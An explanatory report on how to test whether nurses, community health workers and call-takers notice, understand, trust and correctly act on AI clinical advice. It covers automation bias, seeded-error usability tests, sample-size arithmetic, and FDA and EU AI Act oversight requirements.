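# Testing whether trained non-specialists understand, trust and act on AI advice correctly in high-stakes work

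## Who receives AI advice and where it can go wrong

AI advice is a recommendation, risk score, warning or second opinion that an AI tool shows to a person who makes the final decision. In health care and the emergency services, that person often has no specialist at hand. A nurse on a night shift sees a score for a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A call-taker sees a warning that the caller may be describing a cardiac arrest. The developers may have tested the tool on thousands of stored records and found it very accurate, but the patient's treatment depends on what the nurse or call-taker does next. In usability studies, researchers watch people use the tool on real or written cases and record whether they see the advice, understand it, trust it to the right degree and act on it correctly.

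### Specialists, trained non-specialists and the public

A trained non-specialist has training for the job but no specialist training in the decision the AI tool advises on. Clinical officers, who staff much of primary care in Kenya and several other African countries, study for about three years and then diagnose, prescribe and treat, often with no doctor on site. One group of Kenyan clinics has given its clinical officers an AI tool that comments on their notes during the visit. Community health workers typically train for weeks or months and have a kit of basic tests and medicines and a protocol for the most common illnesses. Ward nurses have years of training and know their patients well, but they do not usually interpret scans. Emergency call-takers work from a script, cannot see the patient, and in many services have no clinical qualification.

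All of them can competently examine or question a patient and have the authority to act, but they mostly lack the knowledge to check the advice themselves. A cardiologist who doubts a tool's reading of a heart trace, by contrast, can look at the trace.

Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but only partly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Nurses or community health workers might do worse, since even the inexperienced readers were radiologists, but the experiment did not include them. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations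 Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

Specialists make mistakes too. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a gullet condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even when the AI agreed with it. Physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, according to *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026). Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, ten of which compared how experts and non-experts acted on AI advice. In five of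 those, experts followed the advice less often, and in the other five there was no clear relationship between expertise and following the advice.

Unlike trained non-specialists, laypeople may also not know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to identify the medical problem in written scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed. By contrast, a clinical officer knows how to take a history, and a community health worker has a protocol that lists what to ask.

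Research has mostly overlooked trained non-specialists. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 42 recruited fully trained doctors and three recruited nurses. Outside medicine, by contrast, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that 20 of 22 experiments on reliance used novices.

### Five steps from the screen to the outcome

For advice to help a patient, the user has to notice it, understand it, judge whether to follow it, and act on it. The user also has to keep paying attention to such advice months later. A hypothetical case shows how each step can fail. A community health worker visits a two-year-old who has had a fever for two days. She enters the child's age, temperature and symptoms on a phone, and the tool recommends a rapid malaria test, which needs a drop of blood and about twenty minutes. The child does have malaria, so the advice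 is right.

A health worker would have to scroll past the list of symptoms to see the tool's recommendation to test the child. The mother is talking and the child is crying, and the health worker closes the form without scrolling down. She does not run the test, but we cannot tell from this whether she trusts the tool, because she never saw the advice.

Suppose she does see it, but reads "malaria: test advised" as a finding that the child has malaria. She hands over the tablets without testing. The medicine happens to be right for this child, but it may be wrong for the next one with a fever. A study that scored only the treatment would count the visit as a success.

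The health worker may also understand the message but disagree with it, because it is the dry season, she has seen no malaria for weeks, and she thinks a test kit would be wasted on this child. Rejecting or ignoring correct advice is called under-reliance. If the child also has a stiff neck, which can mean meningitis, the child should leave for hospital at once. But the form has no box for a stiff neck, and the screen still recommends a malaria test. If she waits twenty minutes for the result because of that recommendation, she has accepted wrong advice, which is called over-reliance.

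She may also agree with the advice and still not act on it. For example, she taps "accept", then opens her bag and finds that she used the last test kit yesterday. The software's log still shows that she followed the advice.

By the sixth month, the tool has recommended a test for nearly every fever, and most results have been negative. She now dismisses the message as soon as it appears. This is alert fatigue: people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less after seeing many that were wrong, trivial or repeated. Moving the message to the top of the screen would not help her. Short studies cannot detect this problem, and only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review examined change over time, over two weeks.

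Small losses at each step add up. If right advice gets through each of the four steps of a visit nine times in ten, it reaches the patient in about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If fatigue then cuts the chance of noticing the advice from nine in ten to five in ten, the figure falls to about 36%. A failure at any step may also stop wrong advice, which protects the patient, so making advice harder to ignore also makes the tool's mistakes more likely to get through.

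### Terms from cockpits and control rooms

Most of the vocabulary for these failures comes from aviation and process control, where operators have supervised automatic systems for decades. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They wrote that it is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the danger was. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how it affects the people doing it. Since "misuse" of AI now usually means deliberate harm, over-reliance and under-reliance are clearer terms.

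Skitka measured two forms of over-reliance in *Automation*, a report for NASA. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, and a commission error is acting on the tool's wrong advice. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that was right 94% of the time, and the experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. On six occasions the aid gave no prompt when it should have. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

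The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time, but they followed it anyway. They also did better with it overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. An evaluation that reported only the total would have supported using the aid without revealing the errors it introduced.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Accepting wrong advice once does not prove automation bias. The health worker who ran a malaria test on a child with a stiff neck may have deferred to the phone's advice, or she may never have learned what a stiff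 neck can mean. Alberdi and colleagues warned in a 2009 review that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and therefore the wrong remedy, such as more training when a lack of training was not the problem. It is safer to use the word only to describe what happened and to look for the cause separately.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but run out of time, much as the health worker ran out of test kits. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

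Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much. They failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little, rejecting them and losing their benefits. Lee and See add that trust should change noticeably when capability changes (resolution), and that it should attach to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole (specificity). If the health worker's tool is excellent on malaria and poor on pneumonia, moderate trust in everything it recommends might match its average performance, but she would still trust it too little on malaria and too much on pneumonia.

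### Why an accurate tool does not guarantee good decisions

Across many experiments, people decide better with AI than without it, but they do not get its full benefit. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic. One explanation for the shortfall, from In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, is that people responsible for a decision feel they must contribute something and underestimate how good the tool is.

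Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the conditions under which a person and an AI tool together outperform either alone. They classify every decision by whether the person's own judgement, the tool's advice and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Whether the pair does better depends on how often the person and the tool correct each other's errors, which is not determined by the accuracy of each alone.

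In a hypothetical example, a health worker alone makes the right yes-or-no decision for 700 of 1,000 patients. Her errors are unrelated to the tool's, and she keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Tool right 80% of the time | Tool right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 630 |
| Only the tool right | 240 | 270 |
| Only the worker right | 140 | 70 |
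| Both wrong | 60 | 30 |
| Right final decisions if she settles disagreements by chance | 750 | 800 |
| Right final decisions if she settles three in four correctly | 845 | 885 |

A worker who can usually tell when the weaker tool is wrong makes 845 right decisions, while one who cannot tell when the better tool is wrong makes 800. The second worker would make 900 right decisions by always following the better tool, but she would lose all 70 cases in which she was right and the tool was wrong. A better tool may also change how its user behaves. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which people become less willing to correct an AI that has a large advantage over them.

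The table is based on the assumption that advice reaches the user intact, but in Bean and colleagues' experiment it often did not. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly, but in only 66% to 73%, depending on the model, when talking with participants, partly because people left things out. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, who used web searches and their own knowledge. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. Trained health workers would probably also supply fuller information. But the chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Community health workers would often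 have very little basis for choosing between them, though clinical officers would have some.

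## How a usability test of AI advice is designed, and what regulators ask of it

Developers have to watch people use an AI tool to find out where its advice fails to reach the patient. Makers of medical equipment such as infusion pumps and blood glucose meters already have a standard way of doing this. IEC 62366-1, an international standard on usability engineering for medical devices that the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2015 and amended in 2020, describes it. So does *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The steps are much the same in both, but the names differ. The final test is called "summative evaluation" in the standard and "human factors validation testing" in the guidance.

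The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 version on 3 August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective lists three changes: new definitions that draw on IEC 62366-1, a shorter section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix with a model report. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged, so the 2016 text is still a reliable guide to the test itself. Anyone planning a test should also check which edition of IEC 62366-1 is in force.

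### From a description of users to the final test

The developer first describes in writing who will use the product, where, and with what training. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider users' education, language skills and experience with similar devices, as well as conditions such as poor lighting, noise and interruptions. For the community health worker's malaria tool, the description might include a scratched phone in bright sunlight, a crying child, a form in the worker's second language and a few weeks of training. A developer who writes only "health workers" may test the tool on nurses in a quiet office.

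Next, the team identifies critical tasks, which are steps that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or skips them. Analysts break the use of the product into small actions and ask what could go wrong at each one. The FDA's example divides the use of a blood glucose meter into seven steps, the last three of which are reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do. Some teams work forward from the user's actions to possible harms (failure mode and effects analysis), while others work back from a harm to its causes (fault tree analysis). Either way, the FDA recommends sorting tasks by how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate before anyone has watched people use the product.

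A hypothetical analysis of the malaria tool might look like this:

| Step | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the child's age | Types 12 years instead of 2 | Overdose | Yes |
| Notice the recommendation | Closes the form without scrolling down | Untreated malaria | Yes |
| Understand it | Reads "test advised" as a diagnosis | Treatment for the wrong illness | Yes |
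| Check it against the child | Overlooks a stiff neck, which the form does not ask about | Late treatment of meningitis | Yes |
| Save the record | Saves it twice | Duplicate record | No |

The check against the child is probably the most important task on the list for AI advice, but developers could easily leave it out because nothing on the screen corresponds to it.

The team then runs formative tests, which are small, early tests meant to improve the design. A few users might talk through a paper mock-up while a researcher asks what they expect each button to do, or try a rough version of the software on a pretend patient. The FDA sets no minimum number of participants and allows the company's own employees to take part, though it warns that they may know the product too well or be reluctant to criticise it.

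When a formative test reveals a problem, the FDA prefers a change to the design. Its second choice is a warning, and its last is better instructions or more training, because people forget what they have learned and may not have the manual at hand. If health workers miss the malaria tool's recommendation, the team should first try moving it to the top of the screen. The team then tests again, and may repeat this process several times. A company that skips formative testing and finds serious flaws in the final test will have to treat that test as formative and run another.

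The final, summative test is meant to show that the intended users can use the finished product without serious errors. Participants must represent the real users and perform every critical task on the final design, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or if their knowledge or experience would affect how they use the product. A tool for nurses, clinical officers and community health workers would probably need to be tested with at least 45 people.

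The FDA also generally wants participants who live in the United States, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ between countries. By the same reasoning, a test that found no problems among American nurses would be weak evidence about clinical officers in Kenya.

Several rules for the summative test are meant to keep participants from being more careful than usual. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes a day or more, so that they have time to forget some of it. The facilitator should not help them. Participants should not think aloud, although this is useful in formative tests, because people do not work that way. This rule matters even more for AI advice, since a nurse who has to explain why she is accepting a recommendation may examine it more closely than she would on the ward.

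Observers record errors, hesitation and close calls, in which the user makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. Afterwards they ask neutral, open questions about what happened. The FDA does not accept interviews as a substitute for observation, because some users make several errors without noticing any. The facilitator has to ask directly about understanding that does not show in behaviour, such as knowing that a tool does not cover newborns.

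Testers analyze each error to find its cause. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error say the same. The company redesigns the screen and tests it again, and the error disappears. Promising extra training instead would not have been enough without new test data showing that the training worked.

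### The arithmetic of fifteen users

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to rule out rare ones. If a fraction *p* of all users would make a particular error, and users err independently, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 15 participants and an error that affects 10% of users, this is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%, so the test would miss the error about one time in five.

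By the same formula, if none of the 15 makes the error, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^15 equals 0.05. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a developer would need 299 independent trials without an error, because 0.99^*n* first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299.

| Users tested | Chance of seeing an error that affects 10% of users | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1% | Highest true rate compatible with no errors |
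|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 45% | 4.9% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 1.0% |

The FDA bases its minimum of 15 on an experiment that Faulkner published in 2003. Sixty people used the same software, and Faulkner drew 100 samples of different sizes from them to see what share of the known problems each sample would have found. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst of them found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%, and doubling the sample to 30 added only about two percentage points. These percentages count only problems that at least one of the 60 people ran into. The FDA cautions that users differ, that some problems are much harder to run into than others, and that the minimum could be higher for some devices.

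Giving each of the 15 users 20 cases produces 300 decisions, but they are not independent, because someone who trusts the tool too much on one case is likely to do so on the next. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per user and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same user. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 300 decisions contain about as much information as 63 independent ones. A test with no errors would then rule out error rates above roughly 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent decisions would give. Adding users therefore helps much more than adding cases per user.

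### Testing the user's judgement as well as the screen

A usability test of an infusion pump mainly checks whether a nurse can set the dose she intends. A nurse using AI advice can find every button, read every word correctly and still accept a recommendation that harms the patient. Observers will not see this error if all the advice in the test is correct.

Whether accepting wrong advice counts as a use error depends on what the manufacturer expected the user to do. Under the FDA's 2016 definition, a use error is an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must be one that did or could cause harm, and device failure must not be its only cause. IEC 62366-1 also excludes results caused by a malfunction. If the manufacturer expects nurses to follow a sepsis score, a nurse who follows a wrong score has acted as expected,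 and the fault lies with the software. If the manufacturer expects her to check the score against the patient, failing to check is a use error. Developers should therefore list checking the advice as a task before the test begins, and treat it as critical wherever wrong advice could cause serious harm. Otherwise they could classify every harmful acceptance of wrong advice as a software problem and report that the interface had passed.

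Researchers test that task with seeded errors, which are pieces of wrong advice deliberately placed in a test to see whether users catch them. In a test of the malaria tool, an actor playing the mother could mention that the child screams when anyone bends her neck, while the phone recommends a malaria test. The health worker passes if she recognises the danger and sends the child to hospital. The patient is simulated, so nobody is harmed if the health worker misses the error.

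A good seeded error resembles the mistakes the tool makes. Developers can take examples from its validation data, where they know which answers were wrong. Absurd errors, such as a recommendation to give a toddler an adult's heart medicine, would make users look more vigilant than they are. Users must also be able to catch the error from the information in the case. If the mother never mentions the neck and the child can move it freely, accepting the advice does not show poor judgement. Some of the tool's real errors will also be undetectable from the case information, so users cannot protect patients from them.

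In some of the seeded errors, the AI should fail to flag a problem, because a test that contains only wrong recommendations cannot detect omission errors like those of Skitka's students. For a sepsis tool, the team could include a deteriorating patient whose score stays low.

Generative AI may give different advice each time it is run on the same case. To show every participant the same right and wrong advice, the team can save a set of real outputs and replay them through the finished interface. This does not test how well users enter information or ask follow-up questions, so those skills need separate sessions with the live tool.

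A test also needs a baseline without AI. Suppose 9 of 15 nurses choose the wrong treatment after seeing wrong advice. If 5 of 15 similar nurses choose the wrong treatment for the same patient without advice, the tool may account for only about four of the nine mistakes, and with groups this small even that difference could be chance. One way to get a baseline is to give half the participants advice on only the first set of cases, and the other half advice on only the second. Each case then has results with and without advice, and nobody sees a case twice. Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the advice would give a baseline for each person, but committing to an answer may change how they treat the advice.

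Finally, the cases should cover the tool's good, middling and poor performance, as they did in an Ohio State University experiment with nurses. On a middling case, a tool might give a 50% chance of pneumonia or put the right diagnosis third in a list. Users cannot simply accept or reject such advice, and a test with only clearly right and clearly wrong answers would not show how they use it. Each level of performance also needs cases that are easy for people and cases that are hard, since a nurse may find a case easy when the tool gets it wrong, or hard when the tool gets it right.

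### How many errors to seed

Neither the FDA's human factors guidance nor IEC 62366-1 gives a rate for seeded errors, and a realistic rate may produce too few errors to measure over-reliance precisely. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a realistic set of 20 cases contains one error. Fifteen users would then make only 15 decisions about wrong advice. If six of them accepted it, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 68%. That interval is too wide to show whether over-reliance is occasional or most users are prone to it.

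Four errors per user would give 60 decisions and narrow the interval to roughly 28% to 53%, or somewhat wider after allowing for repeated decisions by the same people. But the tool would then be wrong in 20% of the 20 cases. Users who notice an error in the third case may start checking everything, which they would not do on a normal shift with a tool that is nearly always right. The test would then underestimate over-reliance. It could also overestimate under-reliance, because suspicious users may reject good advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, yet even very experienced radiologists did badly on those cases. They might have done worse at a lower, more realistic error rate.

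There are several ways to ease the conflict:

- The team can start with a run of correct cases, so that users form the level of trust they would have at work before they meet an error.
- It can spread the errors across people. If 30 users see 24 cases each, two of them wrong, the error rate is about 8%, and the test still yields 60 decisions about wrong advice. With a pool of ten errors, each would get six decisions.
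- It can report the first error that each user meets separately, because no earlier mistake has put the user on guard.
- It can ask in the final interview whether users suspected a trick, and when.

The interview question also fits the FDA's rules on analysing results, which let manufacturers label an error a "test artifact" if interviews show that unrealistic conditions caused it. The FDA warns that many such labels may mean the test has to be repeated. The same should apply to successes caused by unrealistic conditions. For example, a nurse who caught an error only because she assumed that a study of AI must contain wrong answers has not shown that she would catch it on the ward.

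A high rate of seeded errors also distorts average accuracy. Suppose nurses make the right decision in 60% of cases on their own, 85% with right advice and 35% with wrong advice. In a test where 30% of the advice is wrong, they would be right 70% of the time (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 35), a gain of 10 points over working alone. If the tool is wrong only 5% of the time in practice, they would be right 82.5% of the time, a gain of 22.5 points. This assumes nurses would treat the advice the same way at both error rates, which is doubtful for the reasons above.

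The realistic average also has a weakness, because it almost hides the 25-point loss on cases with wrong advice. A good average matters little if those cases are the children with meningitis. A report of the test should give the results for right and wrong advice separately, then the weighted average and the error rate used to calculate it.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to submit

On 29 May, the FDA (2026) announced that it had issued separate guidance on how much human factors information a company should include when it applies to market a device. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) is the transcript of a July town hall at which the agency explained the system to manufacturers. Since 1 August, applications have fallen into three categories. In Category 1, the company has modified a device without changing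 the user, interface, setting, training or labelling, and submits only a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2, the company explains why it need not submit a new validation test, for instance because the device has no critical tasks. In Category 3, the company submits a full report with the results of validation testing.

A new AI tool that recommends treatment to nurses would almost certainly involve critical tasks. Whether it belonged in Category 3 would then depend on the complexity of its interface, its history of use and the effectiveness of existing safeguards. The FDA declined to define a complex interface, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex.

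In one of the FDA's examples, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface alone. The FDA puts this change in Category 1, which makes sense if the danger is that users misread the screen. But users may check a more accurate algorithm less, as in the dominance trap that Campagner and colleagues described, and an unchanged screen would not prevent this. The remaining errors may also be of a new kind that users have not learned to spot. The categories govern only what a company sends to the FDA, and FDA officials stressed at the town hall that the same standard of testing applies in every category. A careful company would therefore repeat the seeded-error part of its test after a major change to the algorithm, even if it did not have to submit the results.

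### Decision support that the FDA does not regulate

This applies only to software that counts as a medical device, and some AI advice software does not. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health care professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they do not rely primarily on the software.

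The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January. It reissued the guidance on 29 January with a small correction about time-critical decisions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) contains a full transcript.

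To help professionals review the basis for advice, the FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should give facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA also warns against overloading the user and suggests putting the most relevant information first. In one of its examples, a tool uses a patient's daily step count to suggest follow-up for a lung disease and flags days when the count is missing. In another, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which variables influenced the suggestion, which is part of the reason the FDA regards it as a device.

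Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A tool that estimates the long-term risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts may not be regulated, but one that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours is a device. Software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is also a device, and this includes the sepsis score on the nurse's night shift. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's January revision removed most of the language that made urgent software fail the third criterion and added urgency to the fourth. The Review noted that at least one reference remained under the third, perhaps by oversight. The correction on 29 January deleted leftover wording of this kind, although some of the guidance's examples still mention urgency alongside both criteria.

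Innolitics' transcript of the FDA guidance still includes automation bias, although some law firms' summaries reported that the FDA had dropped it. The FDA mentions both commission and omission errors, and says the bias grows when action is urgent because users lack time to consider other information. The FDA gives this as one reason for treating software used in urgent situations as a device.

The FDA mentions usability testing in only one sentence, which says that in some cases developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. It does not specify the cases or the method. Trained non-specialists seem the clearest case for such a test, because the FDA's examples assume a professional with enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. A cardiologist could probably do this for a list of heart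 drugs, but a general nurse might find the same explanation convincing and be unable to tell that it rests on the wrong guideline. Displaying the basis for advice makes review possible, but only a test with seeded errors can show whether the intended users can catch such mistakes.

The guidance covers many trained non-specialists, because the FDA defines a health care professional as anyone with a licence, registration or certificate from a governing body to administer health care, including practical nurses and technologists. A community health worker or emergency call-taker without such a credential would probably not meet this definition. Advice software for people who don't meet it does not qualify for the exemption, so the same tool could be exempt when a nurse uses it but count as a device when an uncertified health worker does.

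### Guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft

For AI tools that do count as devices, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on how to manage them throughout their life cycle and what to submit before marketing them. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists human factors among the draft's main concerns, along with transparency, bias, data quality and cybersecurity. The FDA had not finalised the draft by spring 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, said the centre planned to do so. Tarver also said that developers should validate algorithms in the population they are meant for. The FDA's general human factors guidance already has a similar rule for users, so developers can test with intended users before the AI guidance is final.

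### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the text in force on 27 July 2026, adds that oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that human oversight is aimed especially at risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

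Under the article's original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

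Awareness of automation bias does not guarantee better decisions, even if an on-screen warning might seem to satisfy the awareness requirement. The students in Skitka's study knew that their monitoring aid could fail, yet they often followed it when their instruments contradicted it. To show that oversight works, a developer would need to measure whether users override wrong advice, not just ask whether they know about automation bias.

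Article 14 does not apply yet. Companies had until 2 August 2026 to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone that deadline. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products that EU law already regulates. Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, so tools for call-takers face the earlier date. AI in medical devices generally counts as embedded and has until August 2028.

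### None of the rules sets a pass mark

No regulator or standard described here sets a numerical limit on how often users may accept wrong advice or reject right advice. IEC 62366-1 lets the manufacturer set the criteria. Article 14 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". The decision support guidance covers whether professionals can review the basis for advice, but doesn't specify what share of them must be able to do so.

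In its human factors guidance, the FDA rejects error-rate thresholds for validation tests in general. It reasons that the tests are meant to find and improve the part of the interface behind each error, and that an error rate from 15 people would be too imprecise to serve as a threshold. The agency asks instead that no serious errors remain that better design, instructions or training could reduce, and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This works reasonably well for a confusing button, which the manufacturer can redesign and test again. It is harder to apply to over-reliance, because a new screen may reduce it but is unlikely to eliminate it, and the manufacturer still has to judge how much is acceptable.

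The FDA asks manufacturers to define success for each task before the test starts. For AI advice, this means deciding in advance how many planted errors users must catch and how much good advice they may reject. The sample must be large enough to test the chosen limit. To show with 95% confidence that users accept a dangerous recommendation less than 10% of the time, a developer would need to test at least 29 independent users and find that none accepted it.

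## Testing whether users understand the advice

A nurse who follows a wrong recommendation may have misread the screen, so testers have to check what users understood as well as what they did.

Users need to understand what the tool recommends, how urgent the recommendation is, how certain it is, and which cases or gaps in the data the tool cannot handle. They can easily understand one of these and misunderstand another. According to *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, the instruction to seek urgent care within 24 hours often makes patients less certain about what to do. A community health worker may likewise know that she should refer a child but not whether the child can wait until morning.

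Users often have to guess a tool's limits and may guess wrong. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes interviews about CONCERN, a tool that uses machine learning to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. Some nurses had changed how they wrote their notes, or said they would, to make the score more accurate. They were used to scores calculated directly from what they entered. CONCERN instead looks for patterns in nurses' ordinary notes, so these changes could make it less accurate.

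Here is how a test might cover all four for the malaria tool, if the screen advised a test during the visit and warned that the form does not ask about a stiff neck:

| What the user must grasp | Question | Right answer | Misreading to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | What is the tool advising? | Test the child for malaria | The child has malaria and needs tablets |
| Urgency | When would you do it? | During this visit | At the next visit |
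| Certainty | How sure is it that this is malaria? | It cannot tell without the test | It has found malaria |
| Limits | What has it not considered? | Signs the form leaves out, such as a stiff neck | Nothing, it has checked everything |

### Four ways to test understanding

The simplest test is to ask users to restate the advice in their own words, as if to a colleague. Testers should not accept an answer that only repeats the screen, because a health worker can say "test advised" without knowing what it means. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, interviewed 15 laypeople, most with a background in science or technology, about a display of diabetes risk. Several did not know whether the percentage meant they had diabetes now or might develop it later. One wondered whether it covered the next ten years or a lifetime. Scoring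 such answers takes judgement, so the researchers scored three interviews independently and settled their disagreements before scoring the others.

Comprehension questions with a right answer are easier to score and suit larger samples. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants had to report the risk they had just seen, both as a percentage and as a number of people. Those who saw a scale comparing the risk with that of flu had 1.79 times the odds of reporting the right percentage, compared with those who saw only text. The odds of a right answer were also about 3.5 times as high for a risk of 20% as for one of 0.01%, so testers should use the figures that the tool will display.

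Lucky guesses inflate scores on multiple-choice questions. If a fraction *k* of users know the answer and the rest choose at random among four options, the expected share of right answers is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 70% then means only about 60% of users knew the answer. The question must also test whether users understand what the advice means, since a nurse can correctly report that the screen displayed 30% and still be wrong about what the 30% refers to.

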